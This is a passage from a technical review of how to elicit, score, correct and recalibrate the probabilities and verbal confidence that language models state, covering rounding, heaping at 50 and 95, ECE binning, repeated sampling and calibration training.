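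Kumaran then showed the models their answers and let them either commit to each one or reply "I don't know". The models' earlier ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across all the tests, including those of four reasoning models that used only the labels. Windschitl and Wells likewise found that verbal measures can predict people's choices, but in the models numerical ratings also predicted choices, and the two formats did not differ significantly.

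Part of the gap is expected, because if a model drops every answer rated below some threshold, its ratings will predict the choice almost perfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the label ratings that the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (typical AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted accuracy (0.49).

The situation also affects whether models use words or numbers. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. When addressing a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. In a neutral setting, most used only one or neither. The accuracy of both kinds of expression varied widely between roles on the same questions. The study can't show whether words or numbers are better,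 because it scored numbers by calibration error and words by how often confident phrases accompanied correct answers.

Petridis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which users overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers and became more confident when explanations were longer, even though the answers were no more accurate. A well-chosen hedge may therefore do little good in a long, fluent explanation.

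### What a table can repair

A table that assigns a number to each word lets an evaluator compute a Brier score from verbal answers. The loss of detail is small. If "likely" covers probabilities spread evenly from 60 to 90 percent, replacing them all with 75 percent adds 0.0075 to the expected score. An evaluator can also prevent answers that the table doesn't cover by making the model choose from a fixed list. For example, a prompt from *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) offers 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain".

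Using the wrong value is a larger source of error. When Liu and Cohan applied GPT-5's values to a different set of questions, the values were off by 26 points on average. If the model's consistency were the correct probability, errors of that size would add at least 0.068 to the Brier score, about nine times as much as the loss of detail adds. A table built from the same model's answers to similar questions should do better than human norms, but it needs rebuilding when the task changes.

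Published tables also assign different ranges to the same phrase. "Very likely" means at least 90 percent in the climate panel's table and 80 to 90 percent in the one Eikema and colleagues used. If an evaluator converts the phrase to the midpoint of its range, a wrong answer labeled "very likely" adds 0.90 to the total penalty under the first table and 0.72 under the second.

No table can supply uncertainty that a model never expressed. In a 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, described by Ulmer and colleagues, ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67 percent of the time but hedged only 7.5 percent of its replies. Counting every unhedged statement as near-certain treats a stylistic habit as a probability. Refusals are also hard to score, because "I don't know" assigns no probability to any answer. The scoring prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives a high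 confidence score to a firm refusal that cites a lack of information, but a low score to other refusals.

Converting numbers into words can even reverse a sentence's meaning. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, one of Eikema and colleagues' trained models sometimes replied that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell did. Michell was the model's own answer, and the table supplied "almost impossible" because the model's other attempts rarely matched it. Most readers would take the sentence as a denial. A phrase such as "my best guess, with little confidence, is Roger Michell" would express the same low probability while still offering him as the answer.

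## Correcting answers after they are collected

An evaluator may notice that many answers cluster at 50 or 95 only after collecting all of them, when asking again costs too much or the model is no longer available. Survey researchers have the same problem with old interviews and have developed several ways to correct for rounded or uninformative answers. Some of these methods must be adapted for language models, partly because a model may give thousands of answers where a survey respondent gives a hundred.

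### From single numbers to ranges

In 2010, Manski and Molinari proposed judging how coarsely people round from all their answers on a subject. If someone has answered 35 to one question, their 40 on another probably doesn't mean "anything from 25 to 50". In 2018, Giustinelli and colleagues refined the method, which now has three steps:

1. Divide the person's answers on a subject into the tails of the scale (below 25 and above 75) and the center.
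2. In each part, find the finest rounding, such as to the nearest 1, 5 or 10, that shows up in at least two answers. One answer is enough if the person has also answered that finely on another subject.
3. Replace each answer with a range of that width, centered on the answer. Trim any range that runs past 0 or 100 or into the neighboring part of the scale, and give unanswered questions the full range from 0 to 100.

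The 2010 version of the rule needed only one fine answer and applied the same width to the whole scale. Giustinelli and colleagues made the rule stricter because a range that is too narrow may leave out the person's belief, which is a more serious error than wasting information with a range that is too wide.

Suppose a model makes the ten forecasts below. In the tails, the answers 5, 85 and 95 show rounding to the nearest 5, so the ranges there are 5 points wide. In the center, every answer is a multiple of 10, so the ranges are 10 points wide. The last three columns give the squared error of the reported number and the smallest and largest squared errors possible for a belief within the range.

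| Answer | Event happened | Range | Error as reported | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 2.5–7.5 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 10 | no | 7.5–12.5 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| 30 | no | 25–35 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.123 |
| 40 | yes | 35–45 | 0.360 | 0.303 | 0.423 |
| 50 | no | 45–55 | 0.250 | 0.203 | 0.303 |
| 60 | yes | 55–65 | 0.160 | 0.123 | 0.203 |
| 70 | yes | 65–75 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.123 |
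| 85 | yes | 82.5–87.5 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 90 | yes | 87.5–92.5 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| 95 | yes | 92.5–97.5 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| **Average** | | | **0.100** | **0.078** | **0.125** |

The reported numbers have a Brier score of 0.100, and rounding doesn't make that figure uncertain. The score of the underlying beliefs, if the model has any, could be anywhere from 0.078 to 0.125. The lower limit assumes that every belief lies at the end of its range that gives the best score, and the upper limit assumes that every belief lies at the end that gives the worst. The 2010 rule would have made all ten ranges 5 points wide and given limits of 0.088 and 0.113. If the 50 was a fifty-fifty answer, however, its range should run from 0 to 100, which alone would widen the original limits of 0.078 and 0.125 to 0.058 and 0.194.

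The method treats every 95 as exactly 95 once a model gives two fine answers (ones that are not multiples of 5) above 75. This rule fails on real model data. Dai and Wang put about 3,100 questions to GPT-5.2, and about 180 of its answers, or 5.8 percent, were fine. Any two of those above 75 would trigger the rule. Evaluators should look at the share of fine answers instead of the count. If a model never rounded, about 80 percent of its answers would be fine, because four out of five whole numbers are not multiples of 5. A share of 5.8 percent therefore suggests that only about 7 percent of GPT-5.2's answers were unrounded, so nearly every 95 should get a range at least as wide as 92.5 to 97.5.

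The method also depends on the model consistently favoring the same numbers. A model that favors 65 when grading essays and 90 when rating summaries needs a separate classification for each task.

A more basic assumption is that a person's belief lies close to the number they report. Gouret compared people's answers with the ranges they stated and found evidence against this. On all three subjects he studied, a statistically significant share of answers such as 70 or 80 differed by at least 30 points from what the person's range implied. The 2010 method gives such answers a range of 10 points at most.

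Evaluators can make the same comparison for models. In Filbry and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about a blockade of Taiwan implied a 35 percent chance in one conversation and 12 percent in another. A range that covers both must be at least 23 points wide, much wider than rounding alone would produce.

### Removing the excess at 50

Keeping every answer of 50 biases averages, as Gouret points out, but deleting them all also removes the answers of people who really mean 50. Some researchers delete a 50 only if the person says in a follow-up question that they were unsure, but this method still keeps uninformative answers at other values.

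Bruine de Bruin and colleagues developed two procedures for correcting an excess of 50s. Each estimates how many 50s people would have given if they had seen a numerical scale, keeps that many, and spreads the rest over other values. After checking the procedures on their own earlier data, they applied them to experts' judgments about groundwater pollution.

A simple version for a model might work as follows. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers about fairly unlikely events, 300 of them are 50, and the other 700 average 20 percent. The overall average is 29 percent. On similar questions with a listed scale, the model answers 50 only 12 percent of the time. The evaluator therefore keeps 120 of the 50s and spreads the other 180 over the remaining values in proportion to how common they are. The average falls to

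$$0.12 \times 50 + 0.88 \times 20 = 23.6 \text{ percent}.$$

This assumes that the model would otherwise have answered those 180 questions much like the rest. If the model gives 50 mainly on harder or riskier questions, the corrected average could be worse than the original. Redistribution also corrects only the overall pattern of answers. It doesn't show which 50s were uninformative, so it can't correct the Brier score on individual questions.

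A mixture model estimates the uninformative share directly. It treats the answers as a blend of fifty-fifty answers, with share *f*, and genuine estimates, of which a share *g* happen to be 50:

$$P(50) = f + (1-f)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{P(50)-g}{1-g}.$$

With *P*(50) = 0.30 and *g* = 0.12, *f* is 0.18/0.88, or 20 percent of all answers, so about two thirds of the 50s would be fifty-fifty answers. The result depends heavily on *g*. If 40 and 60 each account for 6 percent of answers and the evaluator estimates *g* from these neighboring values, *f* rises to 26 percent. Kleinjans and van Soest instead estimate the genuine share from people's background and from the heaps at 0 and 100. Their method would be risky for a model that tends to answer 100.

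Researchers can also ask people whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances, as Bruine de Bruin and Carman did in *Measuring risk perceptions* (2012). Researchers can use these labels to check a mixture model. Before using a language model's labels this way, an evaluator would need to test whether the answers it labels as good estimates are more accurate than the rest.

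Language models usually have a bigger heap at 95 than at 50 when they state their confidence, and the same reasoning applies there. Suppose a share *d* of a model's 95s are defaults, given regardless of the question, and the rest are genuine estimates. If defaults are right as often as the model's answers overall, and genuine 95s are right 95 percent of the time, then

$$\text{accuracy at 95} = d \times \text{overall accuracy} + (1-d) \times 0.95.$$

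On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, GPT-5.2 was right on 89 percent of the questions where it answered 95 and on 85 percent of all questions. These figures give a *d* of 60 percent. The same calculation gives 59 percent for the math problems and 67 percent for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But *d* could be zero on MMLU if the model is overconfident and its genuine 95s are right only 89 percent of the time.

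The published figures are also suspiciously regular. For all six models, accuracy at the favorite value falls by exactly 4 percentage points from MMLU to the math problems and by exactly 4 more on TruthfulQA. Chance variation should have made the drops differ by a point or two, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about the models.

### What rounding costs

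Ordinary rounding does almost no harm to a Brier score, because the expected score rises only by the square of the rounding error, *x*. For a model that rounds in steps of width *w*, with beliefs that are accurate and evenly distributed within each step, the average increase is

$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2} x^2\,dx = \frac{w^2}{12}.$$

That is 0.0002 for steps of 5 points and 0.0008 for steps of 10. Even steps of 25 points add only 0.005.

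Rounding matters much more under the logarithmic score, which is based on the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Rounding a probability of 0.4 percent down to 0 adds 0.000016 to the expected Brier score, but if the event happens, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) points out that an infinite penalty can be appropriate, since a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt.

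Evaluators can avoid infinite penalties by replacing 100 with a slightly lower number, but then the choice of number can largely determine the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68 percent of Dai and Wang's questions and was wrong on 21 percent of those, or about 14 percent of all questions. These errors add 0.66 to the average penalty if the evaluator replaces 100 with 99, and 0.99 if the evaluator replaces it with 99.9.

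Small rounding errors can distort a product of several probabilities as well as a total. Suppose a system has three independent safeguards, each with a 3 percent chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 27 in a million. If a model rounds each probability to 5 percent, the result is 125 in a million, more than four times as high. If each true probability is 2 percent and the model rounds it to 0, the result is zero. In both cases, rounding adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score for each safeguard.

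Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy real forecasts lose when they are rounded to coarser values. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. They sorted the forecasts into ranges, replaced each with the midpoint of its range, and calculated how much the Brier score rose on each question. The table gives the increases in percent. Superforecasters are the top 2 percent of participants in each year.

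| Forecasts sorted into | All, mean | All, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ranges from US intelligence guidelines | 0.7 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9 | 1.2 | 40.4 | 10.2 |
| Three equal ranges | 11.8 | 7.3 | 236.1 | 54.7 |
| Two equal ranges | 31.4 | 22.1 | 562.0 | 141.7 |

The averages for superforecasters are very large partly because they measure percentage increases in error. If a forecaster gives 2 percent to an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. With only two ranges, the forecast becomes 25 percent and the error rises to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as much but still small. Using the ranges in the intelligence guidelines adds less error than using seven equal ranges because the outermost ranges are narrower and so preserve more of the difference between unlikely and very unlikely.

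For the average superforecaster, sorting forecasts into equal ranges caused a detectable loss of accuracy until there were about 11 ranges. Small losses are easier to detect in people who make more forecasts, so 11 is not a natural limit on human precision. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference to how many ranges a forecaster could use, but one hour of randomly assigned training in probability added about two thirds of a range.

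Coarser answers sometimes scored better. When Friedman and colleagues moved forecasts below 14 percent or above 86 percent to the middle of those ranges, the Brier score improved slightly on the typical question. The logarithmic score improved by 7.5 percent, but only after the researchers had changed forecasts of 0 and 100 percent, which made up 19 percent of the data, to 1 and 99 percent. Coarsening helped because many forecasters were too confident at the extremes. It could help an overconfident language model for the same reason, but an evaluator who knows how often the model is right can correct the overconfidence directly.

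### Calibration error with only a few values

The choice of bins affects expected calibration error (ECE) most when nearly all the answers share two or three values. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on one set of 100 questions and 100% on another set of 100, and gets 95 right in each set. An evaluator uses ten equal-width bins, with an edge at exactly 90%.

If answers on the edge go into the upper bin, all 200 answers share a bin. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 95 percent, so the ECE is zero. If answers on the edge go into the lower bin, the two groups are in separate bins. One group is underconfident by 5 points and the other is overconfident by 5 points, so the ECE is 0.05. Moving the edge slightly has the same effect, even though the model's answers and their accuracy stay the same.

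The number of bins also changes the measured ECE. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang report 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, they report 0.115, 0.132 and 0.145. They describe the variation for GPT-5.2 as about 13 percent, but the increase from 10 to 20 bins is 24 percent.

Dividing each bin in two can never lower the ECE, because errors in opposite directions that cancel in one large bin may no longer cancel in two smaller ones. Small bins also add noise. If a bin holds eight answers, all given with a well-calibrated confidence of 90 percent, their accuracy must be a multiple of 12.5 percent. It can't equal 90 percent, so the bin always shows an error.

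Bins with equal numbers of answers don't solve the problem. GPT-5.2 answered 95 on 41 percent of the MMLU questions, so ten equal bins would have to split these identical answers among at least five of them. The bin each answer goes into might then depend on the order of the questions in the file.

It is better to give each common value its own bin and combine the rare ones. Heaping then makes it easier to estimate accuracy at the common values. With about 400 answers at 95, an evaluator can estimate their accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. The Brier score doesn't use bins, so it is a useful check on claims about ECE.

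### Recalibration and what it can't recover

To recalibrate a model, an evaluator takes questions with known answers, measures how often the model is right at each reported value, and replaces the value with that accuracy. If GPT-5.2 is right on 89 percent of the questions where it reports 95, each 95 is changed to 89. The evaluator must then test the correction on different questions, because on the original ones every corrected value would match the model's accuracy by construction, and the ECE with one bin per value would be zero.

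Accuracy is hard to estimate for probabilities that a model rarely gives. GPT-5.2 used 23 different values on the 1,000 MMLU questions, but 20 of them together accounted for only about 170 answers. With an average of eight or nine answers per value, one lucky guess can change a value's estimated accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Evaluators can reduce this noise by combining neighboring values or fitting a smooth curve across them.

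Recalibration assumes that a stated probability predicts the same accuracy on new questions as on the old ones, which may not hold when the task changes. It does not assume that the model has an underlying belief. The next table shows the results of applying a correction from MMLU to TruthfulQA. Each penalty is how much miscalibration adds to the average Brier score of answers given at the probability the model states most often.

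| Model | Favorite answer | Accuracy on MMLU (percent) | Accuracy on TruthfulQA (percent) | Penalty before correction | Penalty after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 89 | 81 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 83 | 75 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 83 | 75 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 75 | 67 | 0.109 | 0.006 |

The penalties are identical after correction because the data are suspiciously regular, and real results would vary more. Still, the example shows that an imperfect correction from another task can be much better than none. But the correction would make the model's confidence less accurate if the new questions were so easy that the answers GPT-5.2 rated 95 were right 97 percent of the time, because it would lower those ratings to 89.

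Even a perfect correction can't separate questions on which the model gave the same confidence. Suppose a model gives 95 percent confidence for each of its answers to 100 questions. Half the questions are easy, and its answers to them have a 99 percent chance of being right. The other half are hard, and the chance is 79 percent. Recalibration changes every 95 to 89, which is correct on average but too low for the easy questions and too high for the hard ones.

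| Confidence used | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95 for every answer | 0.1015 |
| 89 for every answer | 0.0979 |
| 99 for easy questions, 79 for hard ones | 0.0879 |

Recalibration recovers 0.0036 of the possible gain of 0.0136, or about a quarter. The remaining 0.01 is the variance of the true probabilities among questions given the same answer. If those probabilities are evenly distributed within a rounding step of width *w*, this variance is *w*²/12. A default answer of 95 can cover a much wider range of true probabilities than 92.5 to 97.5, so heaping on a few values may add far more variance than ordinary rounding.

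An evaluator needs information beyond the reported number to recover some of that loss. If the records show each question's subject, for example, the evaluator can recalibrate easy and hard subjects separately. Saved token probabilities might also help. A model that writes "95" may have assigned "90" almost as much probability on one question and almost none on another. The evaluator can test whether that difference predicts which answers are right.

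## Ways of asking that reduce the distortions

An evaluator who can still question the model can try to prevent distortions instead of correcting them later. Several popular methods help little, but letting the model work out its answer before giving a number, one of the simplest methods, helps a great deal when there is something to calculate.

### Several estimates in one reply

If a model answers 95 to almost everything, an evaluator might ask it for several estimates and average them. Jhang tested this on four models, again with problems about updating a probability and about combining the success rates of two groups. Each two-group problem had a second version that gave failure rates instead of success rates. The table shows average errors in percentage points, and the last column shows how far apart the answers to the two versions were.

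| The prompt asked for | Error, updating | Error, two groups | Gap between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Arithmetic, then one number | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Asking the models to attach a weight to each estimate raised the three measures by 2.8, 2.1 and 3.9 points. Jhang compared the weighted and plain averages of the replies that contained weights, and their errors differed by less than 0.1 point. The request for weights therefore led the models to write worse estimates.

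Weights can matter, though. In an earlier, smaller test, the weighted average had a lower error than the plain average for all six model setups. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the error was 0.9 points with weights and 5.9 without. An evaluator who has asked for weights should use them.

Asking for several estimates appeared to help on the two-group problems only because of Gemma 4 26B, which made nearly all the errors in the one-number format. The other three models were almost perfect in that format, and asking them for weighted estimates added 2.8 points of error on average.

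Writing out the arithmetic beat every other method, but it may not help when there is nothing to calculate. In the forecasting experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, telling models to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts worse.

Asking for several estimates reduces extreme answers. In the hearsay experiments, Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates, and the share of answers at or below 5 percent or at or above 95 percent fell in all 15 setups, by 7 to 39 percentage points. However, the answers also often responded less to new evidence, by up to 13.7 points. These everyday scenarios have no correct probabilities, so there is no way to tell whether the less extreme answers were better.

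In one test, the prompt states that an outcome happened and then asks how likely it was, so the answer should be close to 100. Asking for five weighted estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers 10.7 points further from 100 but Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers 4.2 points closer to it.

Five estimates in one reply are not independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. For the birdwatching truck driver, GPT-6.1's five estimates had a weighted average of 1.9 percent, compared with 2 percent when it had earlier given a single answer.

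### Asking again and averaging

In separate conversations, the model can't see its earlier estimates, but they still come from the same model. If the errors of *k* estimates have an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates would. With *ρ* = 0, ten estimates count as ten. With *ρ* = 0.9, they count as 1.1.

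People face the same limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research in which averaging one person's repeated estimates helped less than averaging estimates from different people. Averaging one person's estimates helped more when that person had to reconsider from a different premise.

A model's repeated answers can be very similar. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96 percent of the variance was between responses and only 4 percent between repeats, so averaging three forecasts removes less than 3 percent of the total variance. If an evaluator has 3,000 calls to estimate a model's average forecast, asking 3,000 questions once each gives about a third of the sampling variance of asking 1,000 questions three times each.

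Stated confidence may vary more. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that ratings of the same answers by Google's Gemma model correlated at only 0.63 between two runs. A second rating is therefore more useful for stated confidence, but averaging removes only random variation, not a bias that every repeat shares.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tested averaging four stated confidences from Qwen3-32B on four tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive. They scored each method by discarding more and more of the least confident answers and averaging the accuracy of the remaining answers across these steps. Averaging the confidences raised this score from 0.713 to 0.734 but took four times as much computation. Calibration error (ECE) barely changed, going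 from 0.235 to 0.238.

The researchers also tried counting how many of the four answers agreed. This method ranked first or last of the five methods, depending on how they drew the accuracy curve. Four answers give only a few levels of agreement, so an evaluator has very few cutoffs to choose from. Joining the points with straight lines gives the method credit for cutoffs that don't exist. They recommend a stepped line, which avoids this.

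Combining forecasts from different models may not help much more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number of equally correlated models would count as only 1.3. The paper gives correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, so three people count as 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters.

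That comparison may exaggerate how alike the models are. When error is measured as the forecast minus the outcome, every forecaster's error includes the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even if the judgments are independent. For example, if two people independently guess the probability of heads on a series of coin flips, and their guesses average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96. A high correlation still means that averaging the forecasts improves the Brier score only a little, but it doesn't prove that the models share a bias.

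### Averaging over the numbers a model nearly wrote

With token probabilities, an evaluator can see which other numbers the model might have written. Surveys can't do this with people, who give one number and leave no record of the ones they almost gave. Merdjanovska and colleagues combined the probabilities of the two digits in a stated confidence:

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d).$$

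Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The model would most often write 95, but the formula gives 87 + 3 = 90.

On the film reviews, this method separated answers that had shared a value, increasing the number of distinct values from eight to 630. To reach 98 percent accuracy, an evaluator had to discard 39.7 percent of the answers with the original numbers but only 28.1 percent with the averaged ones. Over the four tasks, the score for discarding uncertain answers rose to 0.736, slightly above the result of averaging four replies, with no extra calls. ECE barely changed, at 0.234, so the evaluator still has to recalibrate the answers.

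The formula is only an approximation because it treats the two digits as independent, and a model may prefer different second digits after 8 than after 9. It also treats the 1 in "100" as a tens digit, so it needs changing for a model that often answers 100. Models that write a number such as 85 as a single token need a different version.

### Where the evaluator reads the token probability

Another common measure is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, such as "Canberra", instead of the confidence number. This is a different quantity, and in the Gemma experiments it explained only about 5 percent of the variation in stated confidence.

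The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the prompt under which the answer's probability was measured. The study covered 20 combinations of five open models and four sets of questions. One prompt contained only the question. The other was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that the guess was right.

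| | Question only | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than token probability under the first prompt and a lower one under the second, although the answers are identical. Changing the prompt moved the difference in ECE between the two measures by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average size of that difference, 0.304. In 8 of the 20 combinations, it clearly changed which measure had the lower ECE.

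Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction to give a short guess, not from the request for a probability. This is probably because a model given only a question often answers in a full sentence, so "Canberra" is an improbable first word even when the model would go on to name it. Evaluators should therefore measure the probability and set any cutoff using the prompt that will be used in practice.

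Stated confidence can also depend more on the form of an answer than on whether it is correct. When Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer in its standard form instead of another accepted form, stated confidence rose by 11 points. It rose by only 6 when they supplied a correct answer instead of a plausible wrong one.

### Asking the question both ways

An evaluator can ask for the probability that an event will happen, *s*, and in a separate conversation for the probability that it won't, *n*. Suppose yes-saying adds the same amount *a* to both answers. If the probability without this bias is *p*, then *s* = *p* + *a* and *n* = 1 − *p* + *a*, which gives

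$$a = \frac{s+n-1}{2}, \qquad p = \frac{s-n+1}{2}.$$

With *s* = 0.62 and *n* = 0.45, the bias is 0.07/2 = 0.035 and the corrected probability is 1.17/2 = 0.585. This is the average of the two probabilities that the answers imply for the event, 0.62 and 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

If the bias differs between the two answers, half the difference remains as error. For example, a bias of 0.06 in *s* and 0.02 in *n* leaves an error of 0.02. The formula also fails near the ends of the scale, because bias can't push an answer above 1. Nor can it correct a pull toward 50 percent, because that pull leaves the sum of *s* and *n* at 1 and *a* at zero.

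The three-label test in *Beyond Calibration*, where the average for a single label should have been 0.333, allows a rough check.

| Model and measure | Average *s* | Average *n* | Corrected average | Error before (points) | Error after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.380 | 0.674 | 0.353 | +4.7 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.238 | 0.498 | 0.370 | −9.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, verbalized | 0.342 | 0.713 | 0.315 | +0.9 | −1.9 |

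The correction more than halves the two large errors but doubles the small one, because Qwen's verbalized answers were biased mainly on the negated question. Evaluators should test the correction on questions with known answers before applying it.

With three or more possible outcomes, the evaluator can rescale the answers to sum to 100. Jhang compared three ways of collecting them. Telling the model to make its probabilities sum to 100 gave an average error of 8.7 points after rescaling. Rescaling without that instruction gave 7.4, and asking about each outcome in a separate call gave 7.0. The gain from separate calls was too small to distinguish from chance, so one call without the instruction is the more efficient choice. None of these methods clearly improved how often the model gave the highest probability to the most likely outcome.

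### Asking whether the number is exact

In the dementia survey, Giustinelli and colleagues asked people whether the number they gave was exact or rounded, and let those who had rounded give a range. More educated people were less likely to round a single number but more likely to give a range, so people don't give ranges only because they have trouble with percentages.

An evaluator could ask a model the same questions, but the follow-up should offer "unsure of the chances" as a third choice, and the prompt should leave out example ranges or vary them at random.

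The evidence for these questions comes from people, and a model may call its number exact only because that is a plausible reply. An evaluator can check this with problems whose correct probabilities are known. If the labels are informative, answers labeled exact should be closer to the correct probability than answers labeled rounded. A control group should get a second request for the probability that doesn't mention rounding, because repeating the request may be enough to change a model's answer.

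A test of the model's ranges should account for their width, since a range of 0 to 100 always contains the correct probability. The evaluator could compare each range with one of the same width centered on the model's first answer. If the model's ranges contain the correct probability no more often than these do, they give no more information about where it lies than the first answers did.

### Training models to state better numbers

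Training can change the numbers themselves. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models with a version of the Brier score that covers every number the model might write. If $q_i$ is the model's probability of writing *i* percent, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

If a model answers two thirds of a certain kind of question correctly, it gets the lowest average penalty by stating 67% confidence on those questions. The training requires only that each answer be marked right or wrong, so nobody has to decide how confident the model should have been.

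The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each require several facts to answer. They tested the models on new questions from HotpotQA and four other datasets. The table gives the ECE before and after training.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.677 → 0.103 |
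| GSM8K (math problems) | 0.190 → 0.128 | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.293 → 0.213 |
| TriviaQA | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.372 → 0.174 |
| StrategyQA | 0.147 → 0.139 | 0.220 → 0.182 | 0.281 → 0.182 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.377 → 0.196 | 0.479 → 0.348 | 0.575 → 0.272 |

The gains were usually largest on the kind of question used in training. Qwen2.5 did not improve on the math problems and remained badly calibrated elsewhere. Training improved calibration much more than averaging confidence over three prompts, which lowered each model's average ECE by only 0.001 to 0.023. Training also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the models had not simply learned to lower every number.

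The penalty in this training is lowest when the model puts all its probability on one number, so a perfectly trained model would give the same number each time it was asked the same question, and averaging over its number tokens would add nothing. Evaluators also can't train a model whose developer keeps its weights private. The nearest substitute is to recalibrate its answers afterwards.

### Checking probabilities against decisions

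Juster could compare people's stated probabilities of buying a car with whether they later bought one. With a model, an evaluator can make this kind of comparison immediately by giving it a decision and checking its choice against the probabilities it stated.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, some to elicit a probability and others to elicit a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest.

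For the most capable models, predictions based on a single hidden number ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, and adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. The probabilities that models stated were fairly good measures of the hidden number. Weaker models were much less predictable.

This is some of the best evidence that a capable model's reported probabilities reflect something that also guides its choices. It doesn't show that the model stores a belief, since the model could work out a similar number from the same facts each time. The inferred beliefs also changed while the models reasoned, so a probability given before reasoning may not match a decision made after it.

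Small models often make decisions that conflict with their own probability estimates. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one case, a model estimates the chance that a student will drop out and decides whether to offer support. The loss is 100 for unneeded support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who drops out, so offering support makes sense whenever the chance is above 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. A model that estimates a 30 percent chance and offers no support is making a decision inconsistent with its estimate.

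When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. With step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell to between 5 and 8 percent for three of the larger models. Training on correct decisions reduced contradictions further in most tests, but it helped less when the costs appeared in an unfamiliar form.

Mentioning the costs also changed the probabilities. Yamin and colleagues first asked for each probability five times without mentioning a decision, then asked again in a new conversation that included the costs. Answers given without reasoning moved by 16 to 24 points beyond what random variation would explain. The facts about the student were the same, so the answers should not have moved. Evaluators should therefore ask for a probability before mentioning what depends on it.

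To judge such shifts, an evaluator needs to know how much answers vary by chance. If single answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma_A$ without the costs and $\sigma_C$ with them, the average gap between one new answer and the mean of five old ones is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}$$

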